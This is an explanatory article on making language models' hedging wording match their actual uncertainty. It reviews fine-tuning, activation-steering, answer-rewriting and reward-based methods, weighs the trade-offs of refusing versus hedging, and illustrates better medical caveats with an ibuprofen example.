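Adding one instruction made Claude Sonnet 4's wording about as informative as the confidence scores that researchers extract from models. GPT-5's wording remained almost useless, so the instruction isn't reliable across models. "I don't know" also counted as zero confidence, so some of the improvement may come from models declining to answer.

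### Training on the model's own doubts

An instruction takes effect only if someone adds it, whereas fine-tuning can make hedging the default. The difficulty, as an earlier section explained, is that the right hedge depends on what the model knows at that point in its training. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, solve this by making the training examples from the model's own answers. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, has five steps:

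1. Sample an answer from the model.
2. Split it into separate claims.
3. Estimate the model's confidence in each claim from how many of its other answers don't contradict it.
4. Add a hedge that people usually associate with that level of confidence.
5. Put the hedged claims back together as a training example.

Suppose a model answers the ibuprofen question ten times, giving 400 mg six times, 200 mg three times and 600 mg once. Each 400 mg answer matches five of the other nine, or 56%, which falls in the band for "likely" (55% to 70%). Each 200 mg answer matches two of the other nine, or 22%, which falls in the band for "unlikely". All ten answers go into the training data with their hedges. The model should therefore learn to attach a different hedge to each dose while still giving 400 mg about six times in ten.

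The researchers did this with 5,654 PopQA questions and three small open-weight models. When they put the hedge inside the sentence, cMFG rose from about 0.52 to between 0.71 and 0.79. Two of the three models ended slightly above 0.75, which is what a constant hedge would score. Scores also improved on two other sets of questions, and the largest model lost between 0.5 and 3.6 percentage points of accuracy.

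Adding a separate sentence at the end, such as "It is likely", worked less well, with the three models scoring 0.59, 0.71 and 0.73. Eikema and colleagues suggest that models learn a hedge more easily when it reads naturally as part of the sentence. A hedge inside a claim may also help readers, because it is clear what the hedge applies to.

The method produces odd sentences when the model's confidence is low. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, one trained model replied that it was "unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director". This accurately reports the low confidence, but it sounds like a denial and leaves the reader without an answer. A product would do better to say "I don't know" or to list the candidates.

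Tao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B in a similar way, using only 200 questions. They measured how much the model's answers varied, then had other models write the correct answer in words that expressed a matching level of doubt. When the model was not told to hedge, fine-tuning raised the AUROC of its wording from 0.50 to 0.73 on one set of questions, but only from 0.48 to 0.58 on SimpleQA. Telling the original model to hedge worked better on SimpleQA, with an AUROC of 0.66.

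Fine-tuned hedges can also go out of date. If a developer later trains the model to answer 400 mg, its answers may agree more often even though its hedges still reflect the old disagreement. The developer would have to sample new answers and repeat the fine-tuning after any training that changed the model's answers.

### Changing the model's internal activity

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, control hedging without retraining the model. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for questions that the model answered with many hedges, and subtracted the average for questions that it answered firmly:

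r = mean(activations, hedged) − mean(activations, firm).

The result, r, is a direction in the model's activation space. Adding a multiple of r while the model writes makes it express more doubt, and subtracting one makes it express less. This worked in small Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, and a direction taken from one set of questions also worked on two other sets.

This direction controls how doubtful the model sounds, which was only moderately related to how much its answers varied. Ji and colleagues therefore used the direction to make the wording better reflect the model's actual uncertainty. Across the models and question sets, this cut confident wrong answers by about 30%.

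Much of that reduction came from refusals. Llama 3.1 8B's results, averaged over three sets of questions, were:

| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 48.5% | 46.4% |
| Wrong answer, stated confidently | 32.4% | 22.3% |
| Wrong answer, hedged | 0.0% | 3.4% |
| Refusal | 19.1% | 27.9% |

Confident errors fell by 10.1 points, but hedged errors rose by only 3.4. Refusals rose by 8.8 points, replacing some right answers as well as wrong ones. Mistral's refusals rose even more, from 7.8% to 21.2%. The method therefore reduces confident errors, but often by making the models answer less. It also requires access to a model's internals, so users of a closed product such as ChatGPT can't apply it themselves.

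### Rewriting the answer afterwards

A company can also edit the model's answers without changing the model. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) start with a confidence score, which can come from the answer's wording, the probabilities of its words or the agreement among 20 sampled answers. They correct the scores with a curve fitted to a set of marked answers. The system then finds the five hedges in a prepared list that are closest to the corrected score, and a language model uses them to rewrite the answer.

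Suppose 16 of 20 answers give 400 mg, for a raw score of 80%, but answers with this much agreement have been right only 60% of the time. The system would look for hedges that readers take to mean about 60%, and might change "The adult dose is 400 mg" to "The adult dose is probably 400 mg".

This correction is an advantage over Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which matches the wording to the model's confidence even if preference training has made the model overconfident.

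The researchers tested five open-weight models on three sets of questions. When they used agreement among answers as the score, the rewritten answers had 45% to 59% lower calibration error than the originals. The error also fell by 30% to 62% when they fitted the correction on one set of questions and used it on another. However, they used three small language models in place of human readers, so the test doesn't show how people would interpret the new wording.

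Correcting the scores doesn't make them better at separating right answers from wrong ones, because the curve keeps the answers in the same order. It can turn 80% into 60% and 70% into 50%, for example, but the first answer still ranks above the second. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the confidence score limits what the correction can achieve.

### Rewarding honest confidence

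A developer could remove the incentive to sound certain by scoring the model's stated confidence against the truth. Suppose the model states a claim with confidence c. It earns 1 − (1 − c)² if the claim is true and loses c² if it is false. If p is the chance that the claim is true, the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p)c²,

which is highest when c = p. A model that is 60% likely to be right earns 0.36 on average by saying so and only 0.20 by claiming certainty. Under the invented reward in the section on training, by contrast, the model did best by stating such a claim flatly.

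*Don't Pick a Winner*, the October 2026 paper on conflicts between a model's memory and the sources it reads, uses a reward of this type. A language model first writes notes on what it remembers about a question. A small separate network estimates the chance that each note is true, and the reward determines how confidently to word it. The language model then reads the hedged notes together with the source and writes an answer.

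By design, a true and useful note earns twice as much reward as a false one can lose. For a useful note with probability p of being true, the best confidence to state is therefore 2p/(1 + p). The system writes "I am confident" when that figure is at least 0.8, which means the note is at least 67% likely to be true. The system is following its reward correctly, but a person would probably take "I am confident" to mean more than 67%. A developer who wants readers to take hedges at face value has to weight true and false claims equally.

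Even so, the hedges carried useful information. Only about 3% of the false notes had the wording "I am confident". When the researchers gave every note that wording, the system's score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) fell from 45.3 to 38.3 with a Qwen model and from 35.0 to 25.7 with a Llama model. The reader, which in this test was a language model, made better decisions when the hedges varied with reliability.

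Much of this information then disappeared from the final answers. The Qwen model's claims from memory were 79.9% accurate with its most confident wording and 28.3% accurate with its most doubtful. But 67% of its answers contained no such wording, even though the prompt asked for hedges that matched the notes.

The Llama model hedged 71% of its answers. Its claims were right 70.9% of the time with confident wording, 51.2% with "I believe" or "likely", and 30.0% with "not sure" or "possibly". Because these accuracy rates were closer together than Qwen's, the wording supplied about 0.046 of the 0.97 bits a reader needs to tell whether a claim is right. That is 5%, the same share as Qwen's, even though Llama hedged more of its answers.

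This experiment doesn't show what would happen if a developer trained a whole chat model with such a reward, because the researchers calculated the best confidence from a formula and trained only the small network. They also needed to know which notes were true, which they determined from how they had built the questions and from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Developers can check answers to factual questions this way, but checking open-ended medical or legal advice would be much harder.

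### What hedging can't fix

All of these methods depend on confidence signals whose AUROC is typically 0.70 to 0.85. In two of the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, the AUROC was at most 0.79 for GPT-4 on medical questions and 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o mini writing biographies.

A model could use the signal to decline to answer when in doubt, but it would then withhold many right answers. In the simulation by Yona and colleagues described in the first section, which used a signal with an AUROC of 0.71, declining removed 52% of the right answers. Out of 100 questions, the model would give about 36 right answers and 2 wrong ones, and would decline the other 62. A model that always answered would get 75 right.

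The researchers prefer hedging to silence because hedging keeps right answers available. Suppose a well-calibrated model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers. About 40 will be wrong, but the model can't identify which, so withholding them would mean withholding the 60 or so right ones too. If it hedges instead, the reader gets all 100 as possibilities to check. Hedging is also an easier goal because the model only has to report its confidence. Avoiding every error would require it to identify which of its beliefs are false.

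Whether hedging is better than silence also depends on what a wrong answer would cost. If a right answer does the reader B of good, a wrong one does H of harm, and p is the chance of an error, a hedged answer is worth giving when

(1 − p)B > pH.

If B and H are equal, an answer that is 60% likely to be right passes. If a wrong dose would do ten times as much harm as a right one does good, the chance of an error has to be below 9%. A hedge reduces H because some readers will check the answer, but many won't. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, people answered only about half of the questions correctly when the AI gave a wrong answer with a hedge. When a wrong dose would be dangerous, looking up the label or giving no number may be better than saying "probably 400 mg".

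Confident errors would remain even if every hedge were faithful. If a model gave the same wrong dose every time, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning would add "It is certain" to the answer. The method that corrects scores against marked answers would do a little better, because it might find that answers with full agreement are right only 90% of the time. But it would put the same mild hedge on all of those answers, right or wrong.

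Better probes (small classifiers that read a model's activations) might reduce this problem. Some researchers believe that models contain a general representation of truth, which such probes could detect. Yona and colleagues doubt that this representation covers the huge number of rarely mentioned facts, partly because existing probes often fail on new kinds of questions.

Training can also teach a model the shortcut of hedging whenever a question mentions something rare. Such hedges would look sensible and might even predict errors, because models know less about rare subjects. To catch this, researchers would have to compare questions that cover equally rare subjects but differ in how consistently the model answers them.

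### Caveats that do other work

Some caveats should stay even though they don't indicate whether the answer is right. If someone describes the symptoms of a stroke, "Call an ambulance now" is the most important sentence in the reply, however accurate the rest is. Deleting every referral to make answers cleaner would remove that one too. In Reis's test, models mostly reserved such urgent wording for urgent symptoms, so readers would lose a fairly informative signal.

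Earlier sections describe two other cautions worth keeping, the warning about ibuprofen and blood thinners and the notice that no health professional has checked a message.

"I'm not a doctor" is harder to defend. Most chatbot users already know this, and it doesn't help them decide what to do. Some evidence suggests that a medical disclaimer makes people more willing to consult a professional, but a referral with a reason would probably do this at least as well. A developer could test this before removing the disclaimer by comparing how many people contact a pharmacist or doctor after each.

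### Delete it, make it conditional, or name the claim

Deleting a boilerplate caveat shortens the answer and may make the remaining cautions easier to notice. But the rest of the answer still sounds as confident as before, so an error such as a wrong dose is no easier to spot.

A conditional caveat appears only in certain circumstances. In its 2024 system prompts, Anthropic told Claude to end answers about very obscure people, objects or topics with a reminder that it might hallucinate, or make things up. The rule covered information that would probably appear only once or twice on the internet. Models tend to be less reliable on such subjects, so obscurity is a better trigger for a caveat than medicine or law as a whole.

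Suppose 20 of 100 questions are about obscure subjects, and the model gets half of those wrong but only 10% of the others. The reminder would appear on 10 of the 18 wrong answers and on 10 of the 82 right ones, a likelihood ratio of about 4.6. That would be twice as informative as the unprompted hedges in *Wrong with Confidence*. Readers who already knew the subject was obscure would learn less, because among the obscure questions the reminder appears on right and wrong answers alike. But people often can't tell how much a model has read about a subject, so they could still learn something from the reminder.

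The current rule on children's medicines in the Opus 5 prompt depends on whether Claude has found the product's label, which is easier to check than the model's confidence. The rule is less suitable for questions that have no authoritative source.

The most specific approach is to name the doubtful claim and the reason for the doubt. Yona and colleagues point out that a model can be uncertain because the question is ambiguous or because it lacks the relevant knowledge, and that these call for different wording. A reader who sees "It depends on whether you mean an adult or a child" can specify which, while one who sees "I don't remember the dose for this brand" knows to check the packet.

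*Don't Pick a Winner* provides some evidence that specific warnings can be informative. Its system reports the information in the source, the information in the model's memory, and whether the two conflict. With the Qwen model, it reported a conflict in 76.9% of cases where the researchers had replaced the relevant facts in the source with false ones, and in 12.7% of cases where the source was correct. If one source in ten were wrong, this likelihood ratio of about 6 means that a reported conflict would raise the chance that a given source was wrong from 10% to about 40%, and no reported conflict would lower it to about 3%.

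The warnings were less informative with the Llama model, which reported conflicts in 45.6% and 14.2% of these cases, a ratio of about 3. The researchers also created the errors artificially and didn't test whether people would read the warnings or act on them. Still, a warning like "The website says 800 mg, but I remember 400 mg" shows readers what to check, unlike "AI can make mistakes."

| Approach | Effect on the answer | What the reader learns about this answer |
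|---|---|---|
| Delete the caveat | Shorter, but just as firm | Nothing new |
| Add it only on obscure subjects | A warning at the end of some answers | The subject is one on which the model often makes mistakes |
| Require a source | No figure if the model can't find one | Whether the figure comes from a source |
| Name the doubtful claim | That claim becomes tentative | Which claim to check, and why |

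### The ibuprofen reply, rewritten

The reply in the first section told the reader that the chatbot wasn't a doctor, gave the dose, and advised everyone to talk to a pharmacist or doctor. A better version depends on how sure the model is. Suppose it gives 400 mg every time it answers the question, but its answers vary on how fast the tablet works:

> The usual adult dose is 400 mg, up to three times a day, with food. It will probably start working within half an hour. Ask a pharmacist before you take it if you take blood thinners, have had a stomach ulcer or are pregnant.

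The revised version omits the capacity disclaimer but keeps "probably" because it reflects real variation in the model's answers. It also gives examples of who needs to ask a pharmacist first, instead of referring everyone to one.

Now suppose that only 12 of 20 answers give 400 mg and the other eight give 200 mg. The model should weaken the dose itself:

> I think the usual adult dose is 400 mg, but I'm not sure, and it may be 200 mg. Follow the dose printed on the packet. Take it with food. Ask a pharmacist before you take it if you take blood thinners, have had a stomach ulcer or are pregnant.

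The claim and the caveat in this reply express the same doubt, so they don't contradict each other. The reply also gives the alternative and a quick way to settle the question. If the model's answers had ranged from 200 to 1,200 mg, giving no figure and referring the reader to the packet would have been safer.

The referral should come first if the symptoms are alarming. Suppose the person had written that the headache came on suddenly and was the worst of their life:

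> Call an ambulance now. A sudden, severe headache can be a sign of bleeding in the brain. Don't wait to see whether a painkiller helps.

Here the dose doesn't matter, and a hedge about it would only delay the reader.

If the model gave the same wrong dose every time, it would write the first version with the wrong number, and the wording would not reveal the mistake. An app that can search could reduce this risk by taking the dose from the product's label and saying so: "The label for these tablets gives an adult dose of 400 mg." The reader could then check that sentence against the packet.
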